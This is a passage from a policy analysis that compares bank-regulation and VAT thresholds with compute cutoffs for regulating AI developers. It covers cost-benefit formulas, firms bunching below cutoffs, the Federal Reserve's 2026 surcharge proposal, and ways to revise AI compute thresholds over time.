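The same division shows why moving the cutoff can't fix an ineffective rule. If the basic requirement prevented only 0.1% of the harm, a developer would be worth covering only if its expected harm were at least $6 billion a year. If the requirement prevented nothing, no developer would be worth covering, however dangerous. Raising the cutoff would reduce the waste, but only by exempting firms from a rule that benefits no one.

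A reporting rule needs an extra term on the left-hand side for the value of the better decisions officials make with the information, as in the earlier example of the containment rule.

### The best cutoff for a tax

Economists have worked out the cutoff problem most fully for value-added tax (VAT), which firms charge on their sales and hand over after deducting the tax they paid on their own purchases. Most countries exempt firms whose sales fall below a registration threshold. According to *On the Threshold* (2018), a legal article on small firms and VAT, experts first advised setting this threshold as low as possible. Their advice assumed that collecting the tax cost nothing.

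Keen and Mintz (2004), in *The optimal threshold for a value-added tax*, dropped the assumption. In the simple version of their model, firms don't change size in response to the tax, and the best threshold is:

threshold = (δA + C) ÷ [(δ − 1) × t × v]

A is what the government spends to administer the tax for one firm, C is the firm's compliance cost, t is the tax rate, and v is value added as a share of sales. δ is the value to society of a dollar in the government's hands compared with a dollar in private hands. Because each dollar of tax comes out of private hands, society gains only δ − 1 from collecting it.

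With a 15% tax, value added equal to 40% of sales, an administrative cost of $100, a compliance cost of $500 and a δ of 1.2, the threshold is about $51,700. A firm with sales at that level pays $3,100 in tax. Moving that money to the government produces a net gain of 20%, or $620, which equals the $500 compliance cost plus the $100 administrative cost multiplied by δ. For a smaller firm, these costs would exceed the gain.

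The answer depends heavily on δ, which is partly a value judgement, so two officials who agreed about every cost could still disagree about the cutoff. If δ is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the threshold nearly doubles to about $101,700. Creedy (2016), in *The Optimal Threshold for GST on Imported Goods*, adapted the formula to New Zealand's tax on parcels from abroad, which then applied to goods worth NZ$400 or more. With assumed costs of NZ$5 a parcel for the government and NZ$5 for the supplier, that threshold was right if δ was 1.19. Halving it would have required a δ of 1.41.

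Keen and Mintz also built a fuller model, in which people choose how large to make their firms. Using Canadian data and a 15% tax rate, they put the best threshold at $101,500 in 2002 dollars, more than three times Canada's actual threshold of $30,000. More than half of all firms fell below the best threshold, but *On the Threshold* reports that the firms above it accounted for over 90% of output in all but one of the simulations. *Calculating the Optimal Small Business Exemption Threshold for a U.S. Vat* (Brashares, Knittel and colleagues, 2014) put the best threshold for a 10% VAT in the United States at $200,000.

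A high threshold works for VAT because a few large firms make most of the sales. Training compute is similarly concentrated. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one accounted for about 90% of all the compute used to train notable models in 2023. Models trained with between a hundredth and a tenth as much accounted for about 9%. A cutoff at a tenth of the largest model's compute would have covered most of the compute and exempted most models.

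The comparison with tax is seriously limited, however, because nobody has shown that the harm a model could do rises in proportion to its compute. A tax authority knows roughly what it gives up by exempting small firms, since the tax a firm owes rises in proportion to its value added. If a model that used little compute could cause as much damage as one that used far more, a cutoff that covers 90% of the compute might cover far less than 90% of the risk.

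### Firms that shrink to stay exempt

Economists call a VAT threshold a notch because a firm whose sales pass it owes tax on all of them, not just on the part above the line. Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, show that a notch leaves a gap in the range of sizes that honest firms choose. With a threshold of $100,000, a 10% tax on income and a $1,000 compliance cost, a firm that could earn $105,000 would keep only $93,500 after tax and costs. It keeps more by earning just under $100,000 and paying nothing, as does any firm that could earn between $100,000 and about $112,000.

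The bank surcharge creates a notch, which is a sudden jump in obligations at a threshold. A bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets needs $5 billion more equity when its score rises from 129 to 130. Compute cutoffs also create a notch, because a developer owes the full set of duties for a model just above the cutoff. Fixed compliance costs create one even where a tax rises gradually.

Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, shows that firms shrinking to qualify for an exemption can be a benefit as well as a cost. In the model, every unit a firm produces harms other people, and regulation reduces the harm per unit without eliminating it. The most productive firms stay large and comply. Firms in the middle cut their output to the exemption level, and the least productive would be below it even without the rule.

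When a firm shrinks to escape regulation, total harm rises if the requirement is effective and falls if it is weak. Suppose a firm would make 150 units under regulation but makes only 100 to stay exempt, and each unregulated unit does $5 of harm, for a total of $500. If regulation would have cut the harm per unit to $2, the regulated firm would have done $300 of harm. If regulation would have cut it only to $4, the regulated firm would have done $600.

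The same reasoning applies to a developer that planned a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP and cuts it to just under 10^26. The model is probably less capable, but the developer avoids California's duties. Whether the public is safer depends on how much those duties would have reduced the risk from the larger model. The trade is worse for the public when a developer trims only a tenth of its compute, as in the earlier example.

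Kaplow also found that higher compliance costs don't necessarily justify a higher exemption. When a regulator raises the exemption slightly, the firms that respond are those that were almost indifferent between complying and shrinking. They lose as much profit from lower output as they save in compliance costs, so the only net effect is the change in harm. Keen and Mintz reached a similar result in their fuller model, where firms' fixed compliance costs drop out of the formula but the government's costs do not.

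Another of Kaplow's results qualifies the break-even condition. A requirement that doesn't reduce the harm per unit can still be worthwhile, because its cost discourages a harmful activity. If an industry does more harm than good, society is better off when expensive paperwork drives it out of business, even if the paperwork has no other use. But a tax on output would have the same effect without the wasted work. A regulator who wants less of an activity should therefore discourage it openly, as the tax on interbank loans did in the simulation by Poledna and colleagues.

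These results depend on the assumption that output is worth no more to society than the price customers pay for it. Bank loans and AI models can benefit people who never pay for them, such as the employees of a company that gets a loan. Where those benefits are large, a rule that makes firms shrink does more harm than Kaplow's model implies.

### What bunching reveals about costs

Firms have a reason to exaggerate what a rule costs them, so economists look at what firms do. A firm has reason to avoid a rule's cutoff only if the rule would cost it something. If the rule is expensive, many firms will stay just below the cutoff, and some will give up a lot of growth to do so. The most that any firm gives up to stay exempt is a rough estimate of what the rule would have cost it.

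In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) applied this idea to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking law passed after the financial crisis. Banks with more than $10 billion of assets had to run annual stress tests, set up risk committees with independent directors, report to a consumer-protection agency and comply with a cap on debit-card fees. Banks above $50 billion faced extra capital and liquidity rules and tougher stress tests, and had to plan for their own failure. After the law passed, the distribution of bank sizes became distorted around the cutoff.

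In their model, a bank that wants to grow has to pay more for its funding, so each bank has a most profitable size. The researchers estimated the size of the marginal bank, which finds complying and shrinking equally profitable. If x is that bank's preferred size divided by the cutoff, then:

cost of the rule, as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + ln x) ÷ x

At the $10 billion cutoff, the marginal bank would have preferred $10.97 billion of assets, or 1.097 times the cutoff, which implies that the rule costs about 0.41% of annual profit. At $50 billion, the marginal bank would have preferred $52.4 billion, which implies a further cost of 0.11%. This second estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 0.02% to 0.20%. Alvero and colleagues calculate that the two sets of rules together cost a $50 billion bank $4.16 million a year, equivalent to hiring 52 more compliance officers. This total is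 much lower than banks' own estimates.

A bank that gives up 9% of its size loses only 0.4% of its profit, because profit changes little when a firm shrinks slightly from its most profitable size. Even a rule that barely reduces profit can therefore produce a visible cluster of firms below the cutoff, so a cluster doesn't prove that the rule is a heavy burden.

The method measures the cost to a bank, which can differ from the cost to society. When the fee cap reduces a bank's income from debit cards, shops pay less, so much of the bank's loss is a gain for others. The method also assumes that banks can control their size. If growth is hard to stop, fewer banks will cluster below the cutoff and the estimate will be too low.

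Evidence from VAT suggests that paperwork can deter firms from crossing a threshold more than the tax itself does. *On the Threshold* describes research by Harju, Matikka and Rauhanen on Finland, where many small firms kept their sales just below the VAT threshold. Large cuts in the tax rate didn't change this, but the number of firms clustered there fell sharply when the government cut compliance costs in 2010. An AI regulator worried about developers staying just below a compute cutoff might therefore do better to simplify reporting than to weaken the safety duties.

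Outsiders cannot yet make a similar estimate for AI. The error in measured bank size was about 4% at the $10 billion cutoff, whereas even Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be off by a factor of three. An error that large would hide any cluster of models just below a cutoff. A regulator with developers' own figures could look for one, but would have only a few dozen models to examine.

### What higher surcharges cost borrowers

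The Dodd-Frank study also estimated that the asset thresholds raised lending rates by 0.046%, reduced the number of banks by 0.18%, and reduced the output of firms that depend on bank loans by 0.02%. These figures cover a package of rules for banks with assets above $10 billion or $50 billion, not the G-SIB surcharge, but they show how the costs of regulating banks can reach their customers.

A surcharge is costly mainly because it replaces borrowed money with equity, on which investors usually expect a higher return. If a dollar of equity costs a bank six cents a year more than a dollar of debt, one percentage point of extra surcharge adds $600 a year to the cost of funding a $1 million loan with a 100% risk weight. The true addition should be smaller, because investors accept lower returns from a safer bank. Part of the gap between the cost of equity and debt also arises because banks can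 deduct interest from their taxable income, and the government collects that part of the bank's added cost as tax.

The $23 billion cut in surcharges that the Federal Reserve proposed in March 2026 would save the banks about $1.4 billion a year, at six cents per dollar. If a banking crisis destroys $10 trillion, the $23 billion of equity is worth keeping as long as it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by at least 0.014 percentage points, which is equivalent to preventing one crisis in about 7,000 years. That is a small reduction, but the equity can achieve it only if banks wouldn't hold the money anyway and if holding it prevents crises.

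A bank might also respond by lending less, but the fall in a G-SIB's own lending overstates the damage if other lenders step in. If G-SIBs cut their loans to companies by $10 billion and other lenders replace $8 billion of that, the economy loses $2 billion of credit, plus the expense of switching lenders. To separate the cut in G-SIB lending from the loss of total credit, a researcher has to compare what the same company borrows from banks with different surcharges, then check whether the company's total borrowing fell, which can't be determined from bank-level figures alone.

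A surcharge works as intended if the loans it displaces move to many smaller banks whose failures would do little damage, but some of the danger remains if they move to lenders that supervisors barely watch. The loss of interbank lending in the simulation by Poledna and colleagues is a poor guide to the effects of such a shift, because the simulation probably had few exempt banks to take up the lending.

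### Pricing two compute cutoffs

A regulator can start comparing the costs of two compute cutoffs by counting the models each would cover. The table below illustrates this using the median forecasts that Kumar and Manning made in April 2025 and an assumed cost of $1 million per model for the developer and the regulator combined. The counts are cumulative, so the costs are totals to date, not annual costs.

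| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Added by the lower cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models by the end of 2026 | 77 | 24 | 53 |
| Cost by the end of 2026 | $77 million | $24 million | $53 million |
| Models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 81 | 84 |
| Cost by the end of 2028 | $165 million | $81 million | $84 million |

Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges for the end of 2026 run from 51 to 119 models above the lower cutoff and from 12 to 38 above the higher one. The cost per model is much less certain than these counts, and the total cost rises in proportion to it. At $10 million a model, the lower cutoff would add $530 million by the end of 2026.

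The lower cutoff costs an extra $53 million, or $1 million for each of the 53 models between the two lines. Whether it is worth that depends on the harm those models might do, not on the dangers of AI in general. If the duties prevent 10% of the harm from such a model, its expected harm must be at least $10 million to justify the cost, which is equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $10 billion disaster. If the duties prevent only 1%, the expected harm must be at least $100 million, and at 0.1% it must be at least $1 billion.

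The illustration also assigns the same cost to every model, which is unrealistic for duties that a developer performs once for all its models. If each of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list needed one safety framework costing $1 million, the total would be $12 million, rather than $33 million for their 33 models. Testing each model's abilities is closer to a per-model cost, though a developer can reuse some of the work for similar versions.

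The cost of a new law is only what it adds to the cost of complying with existing ones. A developer that already evaluates a model for the EU can send much of the same material to California, so the second law costs it less than the first. For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues consider it critical that American states align their AI laws. Conflicting formats and deadlines would add costs without preventing any more harm.

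### Small developers and open-weight models

Fixed costs burden small firms most. In an example from *On the Threshold*, a $500 compliance cost is 5% of revenue for a firm with $10,000 in sales but 0.05% for a firm with $1 million. At Clark's 2024 prices, a requirement with a fixed compliance cost of $1 million would have added about 10% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run and 1% to the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run.

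This can give large developers an advantage, because they can spread the cost over more sales and already employ lawyers and safety staff. If a smaller rival decides not to train a model because of the duty, the large developer also gains customers, and the public loses whatever competition the rival would have provided. Compliance budgets don't include that loss. *On the Threshold* argues that high VAT thresholds are fairer as well as more efficient, because they place compliance costs on the firms best able to bear them.

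But an exemption gives small firms an advantage, and harmful activity can move to them. Kaplow cites evidence that American production shifted towards small new plants, which inspectors rarely visited, and that this contributed to worse air quality. Lawsuits also deter small firms less, because a company with $20 million can't pay for $1 billion of damage. Kaplow notes the irony that regulation exists partly for cases where lawsuits don't deter, yet often exempts the firms least able to pay.

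For AI, the case for an exemption is therefore strongest when a developer is small and its models are limited. A small company with a very capable model has the same trouble paying for compliance, but it could do much more harm. Exempting it because of its size would save $1 million but might leave a serious danger unexamined. The regulator could instead lower the fixed cost, for example by providing standard forms or paying for some of the tests. The public would bear the cost of those tests, but that cost would no longer keep a small developer out of the market.

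Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, raise a similar dispute. Their defenders argue that developers earn nothing from most users of these models and so have little revenue to cover compliance. If compliance is expensive, developers may keep the weights private or stop releasing models. Researchers would then lose the chance to examine them, and businesses would depend more on a few large suppliers.

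Those who want stricter treatment of open-weight models reply that a release is irreversible. A developer can fix or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that others have downloaded, and users can remove the safeguards from those copies. The expected harm from a dangerous open-weight model may therefore be higher than from an equally capable closed one, which would justify a larger compliance cost.

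Whether a rule meets the break-even condition depends on the duty it imposes. Testing before release can prevent a large share of the harm from an open-weight model, because it is the developer's last chance to change or withhold the weights. A duty to monitor every use after release would prevent almost none, since the developer can't see what people do with their own copies. A regulator could drop the monitoring duty for downloaded copies and keep the testing duty, which would cut costs with little loss of safety.

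## Revising a threshold as conditions change

A cutoff that is justified today can become wrong within a few years even if nobody changes it, because banks grow with the economy, chips get cheaper, and developers learn to train better models with less computation. The Federal Reserve's pending revision of the American surcharge is a detailed attempt to adjust for this kind of change. Most of the argument over it is about which year the adjustment should start from.

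### How a fixed number drifts

The Basel-style score divides a bank's amounts by global totals, so it doesn't change if all large banks grow at the same rate. The second American score multiplies most of a bank's dollar amounts by fixed coefficients that the Federal Reserve calculated from 2012 and 2013 data. Suppose a bank scores 600 points under this second method and grows 5% a year, as fast as the economy. After five years it has 766 points, and its surcharge has risen from 3% to 4%, although its size relative to the economy hasn't changed.

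Between the end of 2019 and the end of 2024, the combined scores of the eight American G-SIBs rose 18% on the second formula but fell 3% on the Basel-style one, according to the Federal Reserve.

Compute cutoffs go out of date faster than bank thresholds, because growth in training compute pushes more developers over the cutoff while more efficient training lets equally capable models stay under it. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a developer whose largest model took 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's cutoff, will cross the cutoff in about 17 months just by keeping pace. If training methods also become 2.5 times as efficient each year, another developer can match a 10^25 FLOP model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and stay exempt.

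Whether the cutoff should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP. Its last row assumes that chip prices stay the same and uses an estimate, cited by Kumar and Manning, that chip efficiency grows 1.65-fold each year.

| What the cutoff should keep constant | Yearly change | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability of a model at the cutoff | Divide by 2.5 | 4 × 10^24 | 6.4 × 10^23 |
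| The distance from the largest training run | Multiply by 5 | 5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^27 |
| The cost of a training run at the cutoff | Multiply by 1.65 | 1.65 × 10^25 | 4.5 × 10^25 |

After three years, the first two answers differ by a factor of almost 2,000, so no single number can serve both purposes. The first row is also uncertain because published estimates of efficiency gains vary widely. Bank regulators can index a rule to GDP, but AI regulators have no official data series for how quickly training methods improve.

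### The Federal Reserve's proposal of March 2026

The proposal changes how banks calculate the second score and how the score translates into a surcharge.

| | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | Fixed since 2015 | Divided by 1.2 once, then adjusted every year for nominal GDP |
| Short-term wholesale funding | Measured relative to risk-weighted assets; about 30% of total scores | Measured in dollars; about 20% of total scores |
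| Surcharge steps | Half a percentage point for every 100 points | A tenth of a percentage point for every 20 points |
| Timing | Many indicators taken on December 31 | Averages over the year |

The factor of 1.2 comes from the gap of about 20 percentage points that opened between the two scores after 2019. The Federal Reserve considers the Basel-style score the better guide to how dangerous the banks have become, and attributes much of the gap to growth and inflation. Dividing by 1.2 lowers the affected part of a score by about 17%.

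After that, the coefficients would fall each year as nominal GDP rises. For a rule that takes effect in 2027, the first adjustment would compare average GDP in 2025–2027 with average GDP in 2024–2026. If the average grew 5%, a bank that grew 5% would keep the same score, while the score of a bank that grew 8% would rise by about 3%. The coefficients would not rise if the three-year average fell, because that would raise surcharges during a long recession, just when the economy needed banks to lend.

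The smaller steps matter to a bank near a boundary. A G-SIB with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets now needs $5 billion more equity when its score goes from 429 to 430. Under the proposal, the increase would be $1 billion. The Federal Reserve says that scores tend to cluster just below the top of a band, especially at the end of the year, as one would expect if banks were avoiding the larger jump.

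The change to how short-term funding is measured has divided the banks. The current formula divides this funding by a bank's risk-weighted assets and multiplies the result by 350. A bank with $200 billion of such funding therefore gets 70 points if it has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and 140 if it has $500 billion, though it would have to replace the same amount in either case if it suddenly lost the funding. Measuring the funding in dollars would remove this difference, which would help banks with few risk-weighted assets and hurt those with many. Volkova (2026), in *Clash of titans*, reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had raised concerns about the change, while Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley backed it.

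Together, the changes would lower the average surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). That matches the Federal Reserve's estimate of a 0.4-percentage-point average cut. The total dollar amount of the surcharges would fall by only 10%, because the average counts every bank equally and the banks with the most risk-weighted assets would get smaller cuts. Two of the eight banks would be subject to the Basel-style surcharge instead of the American one. The changes would narrow the gap between American and Basel surcharges, which Walker reported was the widest on record.

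The rule is not final. In testimony on December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said she expected to complete it shortly but gave no date, EconoTimes reported. The rule would take effect two quarters after the Federal Reserve adopts it.

### The dispute over the starting year

The proposal includes estimates for three other ways of updating the coefficients, each combined with the same changes to funding, steps and averages.

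| Basis for the adjustment | Average cut in the surcharge | Cut in total dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two scores since 2019 (the proposal) | 0.4 points | 10% |
| Consumer prices since 2015 | 0.6 points | 18% |
| Latest global totals | 0.3 points | 2.4% |
| Growth of the reference bank's score since 2015 | 0.7 points | 22% |

All four methods are defensible, and the largest dollar cut is nine times the smallest. Which method cuts more can also change over time. Consumer prices have risen 34% since 2015, so indexing to prices would cut surcharges more at first than indexing to GDP. But GDP has grown about two percentage points a year faster than prices over the past decade. If that continued, the GDP-indexed coefficients would be lower after about six years.

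The biggest banks want the adjustment to start from an earlier year. *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* (Financial Services Forum, 2026) would adjust the coefficients for all of the American economy's 91% nominal growth since 2012, which would cut them by 48%.

Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial rules, argues in its comment letter that surcharges should rise. It notes that the government used emergency powers in 2023 when two much smaller banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed. If even those failures called for special treatment, the Federal Reserve's reference bank, whose failure is supposed to be tolerable, may be too large. The Federal Reserve's calculations showed that a smaller reference bank means higher surcharges for every bank above it.

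Better Markets also quotes Bowman's June testimony on the surcharge. Bowman said that starting from 2019 "was the compromise that we were able to strike" with other board members, some of whom thought that going back to 2015 would lower capital too far. The gap between the scores can't explain why the count should start in 2019, though the gap is real and the compromise doesn't make 1.2 a bad number. The Federal Reserve board approved the proposals six to one. According to Jones Day, the dissenter, Michael Barr, called the combined reduction in the largest banks' capital requirements "unnecessary and unwise" and put it at $60 billion.

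The Federal Reserve argues that scores should reflect a bank's size relative to the economy it could damage, and that cheaper funding would let banks lend more. It concedes that the banks could become less resilient and government rescues more likely. It concluded that the benefits justify the costs, but didn't put a dollar value on either. Its staff estimated that the surcharge proposal would lower the largest banks' total equity requirement by 3.8%, and all the pending capital changes together by 4.8% (Aiken, Barger and colleagues, 2026, *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*).

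The argument for indexing is stronger than the argument for the one-time cut. Indexing keeps a chosen level from drifting. The cut would return surcharges to roughly their effective level in 2019, which makes sense only if that level was right. Estimates of the right level range from about Basel's figures to several times as much.

Indexing lowers the coefficients most after years of rapid growth, when banks may be taking the risks that cause the next crisis. Better Markets argues that this conflicts with a law directing the Federal Reserve to seek capital requirements that rise in good times, and proposes capping the adjustment at 2% a year. But the cap would bring back much of the drift. If GDP grew 5% a year, the score of a bank that kept pace would rise by about a third in ten years. A separate buffer that regulators raise during booms would deal with the problem more directly.

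### Banks that look smaller in December

The averaging addresses a different problem, which is that the measure can be accurate on most days of the year but wrong on the day used to set the surcharge. In a Federal Reserve staff analysis, Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020) found that American G-SIBs cut their derivatives at year end by more than other banks do. The comparison matters because many markets slow down in December, which on its own should affect banks without a surcharge just as much.

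The proposal also cites research by Bassi and colleagues, who found that surcharges drive G-SIBs to shrink their repo lending (short-term lending against securities) at the end of the year. Other firms rely on this market for cash, so when the banks cut back to look safer, they can briefly make it harder for everyone else to borrow.

Averaging would add only 2 to 3% to scores, but that can matter near a boundary. Under the present steps, a bank with 435 points can fall below 430 by losing less than 2% of them, which lowers its surcharge by half a percentage point.

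The Federal Reserve would require G-SIBs to use daily averages for items they can sell quickly, such as derivatives and traded securities, and monthly averages for items that are hard to value or move. Smaller banks that calculate a score would instead average four quarterly figures, since they have less reason to manage their scores and fewer staff to collect the data.

Averages lag behind changes in size. A bank that grows steadily from $100 billion to $200 billion during a year has an average size of $150 billion, so a rule that uses averages understates its year-end size by $50 billion. This lag is tolerable for a G-SIB, whose size seldom changes so quickly, but would be a serious fault in a rule for AI developers.

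Few people object in principle to this part of the plan. The Federal Reserve (2023) had proposed averaging and smaller steps, then withdrew that proposal when it issued the new one. Better Markets, which opposes the one-time cut, wants both adopted immediately. A regulator that separates fixes to the measure from changes to the level can finish the fixes while the level is still under debate.

### The raised cutoff and Silicon Valley Bank

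The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion of assets. In 2018 Congress raised the cutoff to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion of assets, failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw most of their money within two days.

Economic growth can't justify a change of that size. If the original cutoff had grown by 4% a year, roughly the pace of the American economy in those years, it would have reached about $68 billion by 2018. An indexed cutoff would still have covered Silicon Valley Bank. Congress had decided that banks of that size needed less supervision, which is a judgement about risk rather than a correction for growth.

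The law also let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards, in certain circumstances, to banks below the higher cutoff that had at least $100 billion in assets. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories and gave the lightest standards to most banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, which later included Silicon Valley Bank.

Barr led the Federal Reserve's official review, published in April 2023. It first blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage basic risks. It then blamed supervisors, who did not appreciate how serious the weaknesses were and did too little about the ones they found. Finally, it said the 2019 rules and a shift towards less assertive supervision had made effective supervision harder. It found that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

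The raised cutoff was therefore a contributing cause, but probably not the decisive one. Supervisors were slow to act on problems they had already found, and they might have been slow under the old rules too. But the old rules would have required more liquid assets and earlier stress tests, whether or not supervisors noticed trouble.

Silicon Valley Bank could exclude paper losses on bonds it held for possible sale from its regulatory capital. One of the March 2026 proposals would require banks of its size to count such losses, phased in over five years. Aiken and colleagues estimate that this would raise capital requirements for large banks outside the top group by 3.1%. Other changes would lower them by 6.1%, so those banks would still need less capital overall.

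The size cutoffs may soon change again. Bautzer (2026), in *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman*, reported that banks hope regulators will index them to economic growth. The Federal Reserve is also preparing a plan to update the fixed dollar amounts in its own rules every five years. Bowman said some of those amounts had not changed in four decades and that the burden falls mostly on small banks.

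### Three ways to move an AI cutoff

The AI Act lets the European Commission change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can raise or lower the figure, as Kumar and Manning note, but has not changed it so far.

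California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to recommend changes, but only the legislature can adopt them. If adoption takes a year, the largest training run will have grown about fivefold in that time.

A cutoff could also change automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that applies to any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest existing one. The regulator would fix the reference every three months, so developers would know the cutoff for that period. The table compares their median forecasts of how many new models each kind of cutoff would cover. For the fixed cutoffs, the figures are the yearly increases in the cumulative medians.

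| Cutoff | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| At least a tenth of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

A regulator with a fixed staff would find the last row much easier to plan for, though it is less steady than it looks. The 90% ranges run from 6 to 35 models a year. When Kumar and Manning tested their method on past years, the actual counts for 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11, and the 2021 count was about twice the median estimate.

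Like the Basel-style score, the relative cutoff doesn't respond when risk rises across the whole industry. If every bank doubles its risks, the shares stay the same and no score changes. Likewise, if every developer trains more dangerous models, the rule still covers about 15 of them. At fivefold growth, a model as large as today's largest would be exempt if released 17 months from now, even though better methods would probably make it more capable. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of cutoff depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else.

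Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would also give one company influence over every developer's duties. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is 5 × 10^25. A single run of 5 × 10^27 would raise the threshold tenfold and exempt most of the models it had covered. The regulator would have to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly do not disclose.

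| Method | What it would cover | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act | Models above whatever figure the Commission sets | Efficient models that appear between revisions, unless the Commission designates them one by one |
| California's yearly review | Models above 10^26 FLOP until the legislature acts | Capable models below that figure, for a year or more after the department notices them |
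| Cutoff relative to the largest run | About 15 leading models a year | Models that match last year's leaders, and some of this year's if a secret run distorts the line |

Of the three, the Commission's power to change the threshold best suits a rule about dangerous abilities, because the Commission can lower the figure as methods improve. A relative cutoff suits expensive duties meant only for the leading developers. A rule could combine a relative cutoff for those duties with a lower, fixed cutoff for a short notification to the regulator. Banking rules are similar, since some banks below the G-SIB cutoff must report their data. But the Commission's power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP resembles the Federal Reserve's power over banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, and Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of relying on such discretion, which protects nobody unless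 officials use it.

### A procedure for revision

A regulator needs to decide in advance which evidence would change which setting. For an AI rule, the schedule could look like this:

| What to monitor | How often | Result that calls for a change | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models just below the cutoff, using the same tests as for covered models | Every three months | One reaches the level of danger that justified the rule | Cover that model at once and lower the cutoff |
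| Models just above the cutoff | Every six months | None comes close to that level in two rounds of tests | Raise the cutoff |
| Compute of planned and finished runs, from a tenth of the cutoff upwards | Every three months | Runs cluster just below the line | Change what the measure counts |
| Incidents at covered developers | As they happen, with a yearly review | Harm continues although developers comply | Strengthen the requirement or replace it |
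| What developers do beyond their duties | Yearly | All of them would do as much without the rule | Strengthen the requirement, or keep it only as a safeguard against backsliding |

Models below the cutoff need frequent tests because the best downloadable model recently trailed the best closed ones in hacking ability by only six to seven months, an interval that a yearly test could miss entirely. The table omits increases in the number of covered models because an increase doesn't show that the extra models are harmless. If the regulator can't examine every covered model, it can simplify the duties for the less capable ones or hire more staff before exempting any.

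Lowering a cutoff should be quicker than raising one. A regulator can reverse a mistaken decrease after some developers have done a few months of paperwork, but it may not discover a mistaken increase until after an accident. Existing surcharge rules make tightening slower, with surcharge increases taking effect a year later than decreases so that banks have time to shrink or raise equity. An AI developer doesn't need that delay to hand over test results it already has. When a regulator does raise a cutoff, it should keep testing models between the old and new cutoffs for at least a year, and keep the power to bring them back under the rule without new legislation.
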